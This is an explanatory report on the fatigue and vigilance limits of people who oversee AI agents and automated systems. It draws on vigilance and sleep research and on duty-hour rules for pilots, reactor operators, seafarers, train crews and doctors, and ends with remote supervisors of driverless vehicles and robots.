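A survey like this can show that many people find overseeing AI tiring, but not how many errors they missed, because nobody gave them a known set of errors to find. It also can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue. Companies may give the most demanding projects, and the most AI tools, to people who are already overworked, and Bedard said that many of those affected were regarded as high performers. In its own summary, BCG says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. BCG also advises companies on how to introduce AI, so it has a commercial interest in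 a problem that better management can solve. The figures may still be right, but independent researchers should repeat the survey before an employer bases its staffing on them.

Oversight in the survey also differs from Ana's job. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and her example of low oversight is an agent that completes administrative tasks. The figures therefore compare kinds of work rather than different hours of a shift, so an employer could not use them to decide how long Ana should watch her agents.

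Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led an eight-month study of a US technology company with 200 employees. Rogelberg reports that AI tools increased employees' workload, which led to more burnout, and weakened the boundary between work and the rest of their lives. The researchers recommended limiting AI work to a fixed part of the day. One company is a small sample, but observing it for months gives better evidence of the order of events than a single questionnaire does.

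Approval rates come closer to measuring what overseers do. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a careful overseer would also approve 93 per cent of requests if that many were harmless, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of harmful requests that got through, or the time people spent on each one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

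In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have given up on oversight, but others seem to have switched from approving actions to actively watching the agent, which vigilance research suggests is difficult to sustain.

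Researchers still need an experiment that gives people several hours of an agent's actions to supervise, plants errors at known times and compares how many they catch in the first hour and the fourth. Employers could collect such data themselves by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and could move an overseer who misses one to other work. Managers could also use the data to rank or discipline staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and overseers who fear it may learn to spot the canaries instead of real errors.

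### Standby and sleep

The vigilance decrement does not apply to an overseer on standby, because she isn't watching anything. The concerns are whether she recovers from her shift and how well she thinks when she is called out. For *Extended Work Availability and Its Relation With Start-of-Day Mood and Cortisol* (2016), Dettmers, Vahle-Hinz and colleagues surveyed 132 employees of 13 organisations on four days when they had to be available outside working hours and four days when they did not. The employees woke in a worse mood after days of availability. In a smaller group who also gave saliva samples, availability affected the morning response of cortisol, a stress hormone.

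The effect on mood was linked to a loss of control over free time. The researchers concluded that such hours could not count as leisure, and European courts ask a similar question about standby. But mood and cortisol are indirect signs, and the study did not test whether people made more mistakes at work the next day.

Being on call also disturbs sleep. Torsvall and Åkerstedt, in *Disturbed Sleep While Being On-Call* (1988), recorded the sleep of ships' engineers on nights when an alarm from the unattended engine room could wake them. The alarm sounded about twice a night, as often as Ana's agents wake her. The engineers slept less, and less deeply, than on nights off, and were sleepier the next day. Part of the sleep disturbance appeared before the first alarm, and the researchers attributed this to apprehension. The legal tests mostly depend on how often an employee has to respond, so they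 would miss this effect on a night with no calls.

People also think badly just after they wake up, a condition known as sleep inertia. Bruck and Pisani, in *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1999), woke 12 volunteers with a fire alarm and had them direct firefighters in a computer simulation. In the first three minutes, their performance fell to as little as 51 per cent of normal. After half an hour it could still be 20 per cent below normal.

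Ana's two night call-outs last 15 minutes each, so she would finish both before her judgement had fully recovered from waking. The experiment was small, and approving a payment is simpler than fighting a fire. But the agent probably wakes her because the decision is unusual. A short deadline makes her look more responsive, even though she has to decide when her judgement is worst. Her employer could instead have the agent pause, give her time to wake up properly and let her postpone anything that can wait until morning.

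### How the four forms differ

The evidence is strongest for active watching, although most of it comes from laboratories. The evidence on other forms of supervision comes from tasks that resemble only part of the job.

| Form of supervision time | Likely problems | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Active watching | Vigilance decrement, underload, over-trust | Clock tests, air traffic control |
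| Approval work | Over-trust, too many requests, rare faults | Security and hospital alarms, coding agents |
| Standby | Poor recovery, disturbed sleep, sleep inertia | Employees on call, ships' engineers |
| Later review | Rare faults, fatigue, possibly a small decrement | Luggage search, mammograms |

Moving between the forms can also reduce vigilance. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* cites a series of studies in which people became less vigilant when their workload rose or fell. A request can therefore affect Ana's attention for longer than the minute she needs to answer it. During her day shift she watches 12 agents while waiting for requests from any of them, much like Mackworth's participants who watched the clock and waited for the telephone. Because she does both at once, a break from the screen helps only if someone else takes the requests.

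After two call-outs and perhaps a night of light sleep, she has 45 minutes to review more than nine hours of logs and find the few errors in them. If she finishes early, her employer cannot tell from the time alone whether the agents did well or she stopped looking.

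## Duty limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and rail

Governments limit the hours of some people who supervise machines, because a tired pilot, reactor operator or train driver could cause a disaster. These limits do not depend on whether the hours are paid. An airline may pay a pilot little or nothing for a day on standby at home, but those hours can still reduce how long she may fly that evening. None of these rules applies to an employee like Ana, who supervises payment agents from an office, but they show how regulators count standby when they want to keep people alert.

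### Pilots on reserve

For US passenger airlines, part 117 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations limits a pilot's flight duty period, which runs from when she reports for work until the aircraft parks after her last flight. The maximum depends on when she starts and how many flights she makes. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* sets it at 9 hours for starts between midnight and 04:00, and at 14 hours for starts between 07:00 and noon with one or two flights.

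A two-pilot crew may spend only eight or nine of those hours in flight. eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* limits each pilot to 100 hours of flight time in any 28 days and 1,000 in any 365. Before every duty or reserve period, the airline must give the pilot at least 10 consecutive hours of rest, with the chance to sleep for eight hours without interruption. The pilot must also have had 30 consecutive hours off in the past week.

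A pilot on reserve has no flight assigned but must be available for one. CustomsMobile's *Reserve status*, a copy of the federal rule, distinguishes three kinds of reserve. If the airline keeps her at the airport, every hour counts as part of her flight duty period. On short-call reserve, she can usually wait at home, for at most 14 hours. If she is called in, her waiting and flight duty together may not exceed 16 hours or the flight duty limit in the regulations' table plus four hours, whichever is less. On long-call reserve, the airline must notify her of an assignment before her 10 hours of rest begin, so she can sleep without listening for the phone.

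Under American aviation rules, short-call reserve is neither duty nor rest. The definition of rest, as reproduced by the pilots' union ALPA, requires freedom from all restraint by the airline and from "present responsibility for work should the occasion arise". A pilot who has to answer her phone has that responsibility even if no call comes. The EU's Working Time Directive would treat the same hours as rest if the airline's demands left her free enough to pursue her own interests. American aviation rules are therefore stricter about standby at home than European labour law, although American wage law is usually more lenient than either.

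Cost also influenced these rules. The FAA left cargo airlines out of part 117 because it estimated that including them would cost more than it saved, so their pilots remain under older limits. Cargo pilots are presumably as sleepy at four in the morning as passenger pilots, but a cargo crash would kill fewer people.

Part 117 controls pilot fatigue by limiting the length of the duty day and requiring rest before it. It sets no limit aimed at the vigilance decrement, such as a cap on how long a pilot may watch her instruments without a break.

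### Limits on time at the screen

Air traffic controllers in some countries also have a limit on how long they can work without a break. British rules allow at most two hours of operational duty without breaks totalling at least 30 minutes, and limit the duty period to 10 hours. EU rules require each provider of air traffic control to set its own maximum time without a break. US federal regulation limits controllers' hours per day but not their time at the screen, though they usually get a break after about two hours if traffic and staffing permit. In 2024 the FAA announced that US controllers would get at least 10 hours off between shifts, and 12 before a midnight shift.

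Airport security has a much shorter and more explicit limit. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then take at least 10 minutes away from reviewing images. The same limit applies to hold baggage and cargo.

During the 10 minutes, a screener can rest, search bags by hand or direct passengers, as long as she looks at no images. This makes the rule cheaper for airports, which can rotate staff between tasks instead of paying them to rest. It also means the rule limits attention rather than working time, because a screener can reach the limit 20 minutes into her day and still work the rest of her shift.

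The requirement applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted, so a screener with few passengers may sit at the machine for longer. Vigilance research gives some reason to question this exception, since waiting for a rare signal can also tire people. The word "normally" also allows airports some exceptions. The 20-minute limit is not an exact scientific threshold. In Mackworth's clock test, detection was only moderately lower in the second half-hour than in the first, and the specialists who read mammograms showed no clear decline.

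An employer could still adopt the rule for AI overseers without much difficulty. If Ana watched her agents for 20 minutes out of every 30, that would total five hours and 20 minutes of her eight-hour shift. She could do paperwork in the other 10 minutes, but someone else would have to watch the agents and take their requests, or the agents would have to pause. Otherwise the limit would create regular gaps in oversight.

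### Reactor operators

Reactor operators resemble Ana more than pilots do, because they monitor an automated process in which they seldom have to intervene. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, limits their hours in part 26 of its regulations. According to eCFR's *Work hours*, they may work no more than 16 hours in any 24 hours, 26 hours in any 48 hours and 72 hours in any seven days. They must have a 10-hour break between work periods, or eight hours when a crew changes schedule, and a 34-hour break in any nine days. Plants must either provide a minimum number of days off or keep each operator's average to 54 hours a week or less, measured over up to six weeks.

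Plants count these hours differently from employers applying wage law. When Ana's employer frees her from all duties for a half-hour lunch, American federal law does not count that time as work. The NRC does count a reactor operator's lunch, even if a colleague has taken over the controls, unless she has a reasonable opportunity and a suitable place to sleep. It counts the break because half an hour in a canteen doesn't restore much alertness.

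The rules are more lenient about phone calls at home. A plant may disregard unscheduled work that an operator does off site, such as giving technical advice by telephone, if it totals no more than a "nominal 30 minutes" in the break between two shifts. Time spent waiting for a call doesn't count at all, since she is performing no duties. The allowance means a plant doesn't have to cancel an operator's next shift because she answered a short question at dinner. But it limits only the total length of the calls, so three 10-minute calls at midnight, two and four would fit within it and leave the operator badly rested.

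The NRC recognises that fatigue can come from stress, sleep disorders, accumulated lack of sleep and disrupted body rhythms as well as long hours. Its rules therefore also provide for fatigue assessments of individual operators, who can declare themselves too tired to work. Each year, every plant must review the hours people worked and the exceptions it granted, and use them to judge whether it has enough staff. An employer of AI overseers could use standby records in the same way if it kept them.

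### Who has to be in the control room

The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* also requires a senior operator in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and a licensed operator or another senior operator at the controls. A single running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site per shift.

These requirements used to be weaker. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted, an operator had to be at the controls, but the senior operator could be away from the plant if she was "readily available on call". According to NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the commission introduced the minimum shift crew in 1983, in the aftermath of the accident. This in effect required the senior operator to be at the plant rather than on call.

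The NRC takes even short absences seriously. *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes how the control room at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina fell below its minimum staffing for about four minutes on 28 November 1994, while the reactor was at power. Both reactor operators had left, so only the senior operator and three unlicensed staff remained. Trainees were sitting at the controls. One of them realised that nobody licensed was supervising him, and the senior operator paged an operator to come back.

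For new designs, the NRC now lets companies propose their own staffing. Under part 53 of its regulations (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*), a company whose reactor depends on operators to limit an accident must use studies of how people perform the work to show that its proposed crew is large enough. If the reactor can limit an accident without operators, the company must still have enough of them to monitor it continually and to have someone responsible for it at all times. In both cases, an operator must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever she is.

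The guidance to NRC reviewers covers information that an auditor of AI oversight might also want. A company has to state how many reactors each operator is responsible for and who will help when a problem falls outside procedures and training. If that expert is off site, the company must also give the expected response time. This approach suits new technology better than a fixed number does, but its safety depends on how good the studies are and how critically the NRC reads them.

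The NRC amended part 26 in March 2026 but kept the 16-, 26- and 72-hour maximums. In June, it proposed a wider revision of its security and fitness-for-duty rules (NRC, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury explains that plants could use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days if outside events forced staff to remain on site.

The commission also grants individual exemptions. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK* reports that, for 60 days from 6 January 2026, the commission let some workers at the Palisades plant in Michigan follow the looser limits for reactor outages. Those limits require fewer days off but still cap work at 16 hours in a day and 72 in a week.

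### Seafarers and the unattended engine room

According to Seafarers' Rights International, international shipping rules let a country choose between limiting work and requiring rest. It can limit work to 14 hours in any 24 and 72 in any seven days, or require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days. The rest requirement allows up to 91 hours of work a week, 19 more than the work limit.

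The rules also require that rest be divided into no more than two periods a day, one of them at least six hours long, with no more than 14 hours between periods. The 2010 amendments to the international convention on training and watchkeeping allow exceptions, including a temporary reduction to 70 hours of rest a week. The Isle of Man Ship Registry does not recognise these exceptions, so the minimum can depend on a ship's flag.

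On ships whose engine rooms are unattended at night, an engineer on call sleeps on board until an alarm wakes him. The Maritime Labour Convention, reproduced by EduMaritime, entitles him to "an adequate compensatory rest period" if call-outs disturb his normal rest. The time he spends waiting still counts as rest, although he can't leave the ship. The classification depends on the industry, since a German doctor asleep in her hospital's on-call room would count as working under the EU's general rules.

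The convention doesn't define "adequate". An engineer who loses 30 minutes to an alarm at 03:00 may need more than 30 minutes to recover, particularly if he can't get back to sleep. He also gets no extra rest after a quiet night, although the ships' engineers Torsvall and Åkerstedt studied slept worse even before the first alarm. But the principle is useful for overseers because it lets an employer respond to how disturbed a night was instead of treating all standby alike.

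Many ships have to use an alarm that detects inactivity by the officer keeping watch on the bridge. If the officer doesn't respond at a set interval of between three and 12 minutes, the alarm sounds and eventually summons other officers. It can detect that an officer has fallen asleep or collapsed, but an officer can respond to it and still miss another ship.

### Limbo time on American railways

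US law has limited the hours of railway workers since 1907. By the end of the twentieth century, a train crew could be on duty for no more than 12 consecutive hours and then had to have at least 10 hours off. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Hours of Service Compliance Manual* (2013) traces the main changes to the law since then.

A freight train can be far from any station when its crew reaches the duty limit. The crew must stop operating the train and wait for replacements and a ride to the place of final release. Railway workers call this ride deadheading, and the law counted it as neither time on duty nor time off. In 1996 the US Supreme Court held, in a dispute between the locomotive engineers' union and the Santa Fe railway, that time spent waiting for the ride had the same status. Time with this status became known as limbo time.

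Suppose a crew starts at noon and reaches its 12-hour limit at midnight. If a van arrives at 04:00 and takes an hour to reach the terminal, the crew has been away from home for 17 hours. The last five hours were not rest, because the crew could not go home and rest began only on release. They were limbo time, which had no limit of its own, so the railway broke no rule on hours by sending the van late.

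The National Transportation Safety Board investigated a 2004 collision at Macdona, Texas, that released chlorine gas and killed three people. It concluded that fatigue had contributed and asked the railway regulator to limit limbo time. Long waits pushed crews' sleep to odd hours and made it harder to prepare for the next shift, even though tired crews were not driving trains while they waited.

In the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, Congress limited limbo time after a 12-hour duty to 40 hours a month for the first year (text on CustomsMobile) and 30 hours a month after that. Delays caused by accidents, track obstructions, acts of God and some equipment failures do not count towards the limit. The law also limits the total time spent on duty, waiting for transport and in any other mandatory service to 276 hours a month (FRA copy of the law), or about 64 hours a week.

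If duty and limbo time together exceed 12 hours, the Act also requires the railway to add the excess to the crew's next rest. The crew in the example spent 17 hours on duty and in limbo, so it would get 15 hours off instead of 10. Railways may not disturb the 10-hour minimum rest with phone calls or messages, except in an emergency. In its 2012 interpretations, the FRA considered whether a railway could still call an employee just to report a delayed start.

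Congress kept limbo time as a separate category, perhaps because counting it all as duty would have meant a violation every time the van collecting a crew was late. But once limbo time had a monthly limit and led to extra required rest, railways had a reason to collect their crews sooner. Overseers' standby can cause a similar problem if an employer doesn't count it as work in the payroll or as rest in the staffing plan, and sets no limit on it.

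### The trials of doctors' hours

These rules assume that people perform better when they work shorter hours. Hospitals have tested this in large trials with residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. US training programmes must limit residents to an average of 80 hours a week. When residents are on call at home, the hours they work count towards the 80, but the hours they spend waiting do not. From 2011 the rules also limited first-year residents to 16 hours at a stretch, and more senior residents to 24 hours plus a few more for handing over patients.

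The FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to follow either standard or flexible rules for a year from July 2014. Flexible programmes kept the 80-hour limit but could ignore the rules on shift length and minimum time off between shifts. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues reported in 2016 that, among almost 139,000 patients, 9.1 per cent of those in the flexible group died or had a serious complication within 30 days of surgery, compared with 9.0 per cent in the standard group.

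Longer shifts also let residents finish what they had started more often. In the flexible group, 7 per cent said they had left during an operation because of the rules, compared with 13 per cent in the standard group. Residents in the flexible group were less likely to hand over a patient at a critical time, but more likely to say that their schedule harmed their lives outside the hospital. In 2017, the programmes' accrediting body again allowed first-year residents to work 24-hour shifts.

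The iCOMPARE trial did much the same in 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015 and 2016. Deaths within 30 days fell from 12.6 to 12.5 per cent in the flexible programmes and from 12.7 to 12.2 per cent in the standard ones. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues found the flexible rules no worse than the standard ones, using a margin of one percentage point set in advance. This does not prove that the two were equally safe, because a difference of half a percentage point would fall within that margin and could still matter a great deal in a large hospital system.

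Neither trial compared tired doctors with well-rested ones. In each trial, both groups could work up to 80 hours a week. A sleep study within iCOMPARE found that first-year residents averaged about 6.9 hours of sleep a day under the flexible rules and 7.0 under the standard rules, but it could not rule out a meaningful loss of alertness in the flexible group. Deaths are also an insensitive measure of residents' performance, since senior doctors and nurses catch many of their mistakes.

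Researchers in the ROSTERS trial measured mistakes directly, by watching residents at work and reviewing records for serious errors. The residents, in six paediatric intensive care units, alternated between a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of no more than 16. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported in 2020 that residents made more errors on the schedule with shorter shifts, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0.

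The units had changed the shifts without adding enough residents. Residents cared for an average of 8.8 patients each on the shorter schedule and 6.7 on the longer one. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the shorter shifts no longer had a higher error rate. The adjusted result is less reliable than the randomized comparison, because busy units may differ in other ways. The shorter shifts had more errors in three units, about the same number in two and fewer in one.

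An earlier experiment by Landrigan and colleagues found the opposite in two intensive care units in Boston. First-year residents made 36 per cent more serious errors on a traditional schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours than on one that limited shifts to 16 hours. On the shorter schedule, four residents shared the work that three had done before. The two results are compatible if rest helps only when the employer also controls the workload. A rise in workload like the one in ROSTERS would take Ana from 12 agents to about 16, which might cancel the benefit of a shorter shift.

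Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, when information can get lost. Better handovers can reduce this risk. In a study of nine children's hospitals that Amy Starmer and colleagues published in 2014, medical errors fell by 23 per cent after residents learned a standard method for handing over patients. But the study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

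The nuclear rules let plants leave handovers out of an operator's work hours, so an operator near her limit can still take the time to explain what the reactor has been doing. Someone overseeing AI agents may need to explain just as much, including which agents are running, what they have asked for and which approvals are still open.

### Where each rule would stop Ana

If each rule applied to Ana's day, with her agents in place of aircraft, images, trains or patients, its effect would depend partly on whether it covers attention, duty or rest.

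| Rule | When it would stop her | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray screeners, EU | 09:20 | She has watched for 20 minutes and needs 10 minutes away from the screen |
| Air traffic controllers, UK | 11:00 | She has worked for two hours and needs breaks totalling 30 minutes |
| Airline pilots, US | 17:00 | She needs 10 hours of rest before she can start reserve at home |
| Train crews, US | 21:00 | She has been on duty for 12 hours, including the short gaps between requests |
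| Reactor operators, US | After the first night call-out | Her work at home exceeds 30 minutes, so she probably needs a new 10-hour break |
| Seafarers | No fixed time | The call-outs entitle her to compensatory rest of unspecified length |
| Residents, US | Never | Her 48.75 hours of activity are below the 80-hour limit |

She would have to stop in the evening under the train rule, because gaps of less than four hours count as duty and hers average 47 minutes. She could not receive another routine call until 07:00. On later days she would reach the limit at 20:15, since her morning review starts at 08:15.

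Under the nuclear rule, Ana's six evening requests use up the whole 30-minute allowance. If the first call-out then ended at 03:15, she could not start work again until 13:15, and a second call-out would delay her further. The staffing rule would affect her employer sooner, because when she goes home with her phone at 17:00, another qualified person would have to be in the control room for the reactor to keep running.

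## Remote supervisors of driverless vehicles, drones and robots

Pilots, reactor operators and train crews all have some form of duty limit. The people whose work most resembles Ana's supervise driverless cars, trucks and robots, and their employers largely decide how long they work and how many machines they look after.

People who oversee driverless vehicles do three jobs. A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the road while the automated system drives, and takes over if it makes a mistake. A remote driver steers the vehicle from somewhere else, using live video. A remote assistant responds to requests for help from a vehicle that drives itself, such as how to get around an unusual road closure, and the vehicle's software determines whether and how to act on the response. The safety driver's work is active watching, and the remote assistant's is approval work. The remote driver operates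 the machine herself, so the law more easily recognises what she does as work.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the safety driver's job required and why she was doing it alone.

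She had to watch the road and the system, with her hands over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes. It combined the jobs after installing the tablet, which made note-taking simpler and let the company run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her of her duties.

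The car's design relied heavily on the operator. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her correctly. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for a second in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time.

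Long hours don't explain the crash. The operator had come on shift at 7.30 p.m. and had been driving for about 45 minutes when the car hit the pedestrian at 9.58 p.m. She had got home from work at 3.15 a.m. that day, but then had seven hours to sleep, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours of driving, so she wasn't due one yet. Of the duty limits in other industries, only the 20-minute limit for X-ray screeners would have taken her off the task before the crash. Even that limit would probably not have helped, because the show was playing for the whole trip.

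The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, its term for over-trust. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. She broke a clear rule against using a phone, but she was not the only operator to do so. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the same rule. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The true number was probably higher, because Uber seldom checked the cameras inside the cars and usually did so only after someone reported a problem.

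Managers could have found out what this operator was doing. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, and each car recorded its operator on video. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours to four per shift, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The second person and the camera address what went wrong in Tempe more directly than the shorter hours do, but the hours still matter because even a driver who follows the rules can become less attentive after watching for a long time.

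### Remote assistants for robotaxis and trucks

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compares its remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. The assistants cannot steer or brake, and the trucks are designed to pull over safely if they get no answer.

The boundary between advising and driving is sometimes unclear. As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff may take direct control of a stuck car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at two miles per hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

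Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although some would have been parked or charging. The company keeps its actual ratio confidential. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, said in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year.

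Neither figure is directly comparable to Ana's 12 agents, because Ana watches all 12 while a Waymo assistant watches no particular car. When a car requests help, Waymo's software sends the request to an available assistant, who typically answers within seconds and then waits for a request from another car. Waymo says the car usually resolves the situation before anyone answers. Adding cars therefore doesn't divide an assistant's attention the way adding agents would divide Ana's, but it can produce more requests than the assistants on duty can answer.

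Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars need help. Waymo provides more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 for each hour an assistant is on duty. If every trip led to one 30-second request, assistants would be busy for 17 minutes an hour. With four requests per trip, they would have 68 minutes of work an hour. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

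Older figures are inconclusive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" of its system in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may refer to different kinds of event. In its 2026 letter, Waymo said requests per mile had fallen considerably over time.

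A remote assistant's quick answer can still be dangerous. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had told Markey that their systems would reject unsafe advice, but this case shows that the software doesn't always catch an assistant's mistake. One incident doesn't show how often such errors occur, and Markey's office has a reason to emphasise them because it wants stricter regulation.

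The companies were more open about working hours. Four of them gave details of their shifts and breaks.

| Company | Usual shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9 hours, including nights | Assistants can log out when tired |
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
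| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |

Aurora's staff alternate between three and four 12-hour shifts a week, an average of 42 hours. A 12-hour night is long for someone who has to give good advice at short notice, but the risk is lower because the truck can stop without an answer. Aurora also lets staff report fatigue and take time off for it without punishment.

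May Mobility's assistants are at work for 8 hours and 15 minutes. The company excludes lunch and describes this as a shift of 7 hours and 45 minutes, of which it counts 6 hours and 55 minutes as active work. Unlike many employers, it publishes enough detail for an outsider to account for the difference.

Waymo's arrangement may be the most useful for employers of AI overseers. When an assistant logs out, the software immediately starts sending requests to someone else instead, so no car is left waiting for her during a break. Ana's employer could do the same with payment approvals if it had several people on duty, but someone would also need to take over Ana's monitoring.

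These letters describe policies, which staff may not follow. Uber also had a policy on phones. Waymo says in its letter that it assesses assistants partly on how long they take to handle requests, and that it suspends the certification of those who make mistakes until they retrain. This may make some assistants hesitate to log out or admit an error, but the letter contains no data on how often they take breaks.

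### Robots in Japan, supervisors in Manila

About 60 people in a Manila office supervise robots that restock shelves in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. The Tokyo company Telexistence makes the robots, and the Philippine firm Astro Robotics employs the staff, who monitor the robots around the clock. When a robot drops a can, someone puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help it pick the can up, according to a report by the news site Rest of World quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*.

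The job therefore combines watching with remote control. According to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, each employee supervises up to 50 robots and intervenes about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, or roughly once every ten minutes, for up to five minutes at a time. If every intervention took the full five minutes, the employee would spend more than half the shift in the headset, with up to 49 other robots running unattended during that time.

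Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that staff have to intervene about 4 per cent of the time. This may refer to the share of items the robots handle. It can hardly refer to each robot's running time, because a worker supervising 50 robots would then have about two needing help at any given moment, and she can help only one. In 2022, Telexistence said its robots worked without human help 98 per cent of the time, according to the South China Morning Post. A customer needs to know what such a percentage measures to work out how many supervisors its robots need.

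The staff in Manila earn between $250 and $315 a month, or roughly $1.44 to $1.82 an hour for a 40-hour week. At Tesla, people who control robots while wearing motion-capture suits and headsets have earned $25 to $48 an hour for seven-hour shifts, according to DigiconAsia. They reported neck and back pain and severe motion sickness. Their work is probably more physical than the job in Manila, so location is probably not the only reason for the pay gap. Low wages make it affordable to keep a person watching, which could improve oversight if the employer used the savings to give each person fewer robots.

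### What the rules require

Germany has some of the most detailed rules on remote driving. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025, allows a person outside a vehicle to drive it on public roads in approved areas. The remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time. She must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years, meet the medical standards for drivers who carry passengers, and be employed by the vehicle's keeper. She must also be in Germany, so companies cannot move the job abroad.

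The remote driver's training must cover delays in the video signal, workload and the motion sickness that screens can cause. The vehicle's keeper must check regularly that she still drives safely, by accompanying her, recording her journeys or testing her in a simulator. The law treats her as the driver whenever she controls the vehicle or is supposed to control it, so she remains responsible if she stops paying attention.

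The regulation sets no special limit on her hours. It requires her to follow the existing rules on driving and rest times, but those mainly cover heavy goods vehicles and buses. Someone who drives ordinary cars remotely all day may be protected only by the general working-time limits. The keeper must have a "sufficient" number of remote drivers, but the regulation doesn't say how to calculate that number. It does require each keeper to commission independent research on how the work affects remote drivers, with annual interim reports and a final report after three years. Because the regulation expires at the end of November 2030, the government should have some of this evidence before it decides what to do next.

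The limit of one vehicle per person applies to remote driving, not to the supervision of vehicles that drive themselves. *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2024), the transport ministry's draft of the remote-driving regulation, explains that Germany regulates self-driving vehicles separately, under rules that took effect in July 2022. A company's legal duties can therefore depend on whether its staff steer the vehicle or only approve its proposed actions.

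The United States has no federal standards for remote assistants, according to Markey's office. An industry group published voluntary guidance on their training and duties in 2023, and Waymo paid for an outside audit of its compliance. California has binding rules on remote operators' training, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its programme meets them.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to hold an operator's licence if its vehicles travel without a person on board who can take responsibility for them. This requirement makes the company answerable for oversight, whichever employee is on duty. The Act leaves many of the detailed conditions to later regulations.

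China has gone further by setting a ratio. Trial guidelines issued by its transport ministry in December 2023 let fully automated taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees, with no more than three vehicles per officer. Pony.ai's goal of 30 vehicles per assistant is ten times as high, but a remote assistant who answers occasional questions may not do the same job as a remote safety officer. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it sets the same limit whether a fleet needs help every minute or once a day.

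Under the ordinary US rules for small commercial drones, a pilot may not fly more than one at a time or let it out of sight without an FAA waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Each company would have an operations supervisor with overall responsibility and flight coordinators who oversee the drones and intervene when necessary. Like the British Act, the proposal would shift responsibility from the individual at the controls to the organisation that decides how many people to employ.

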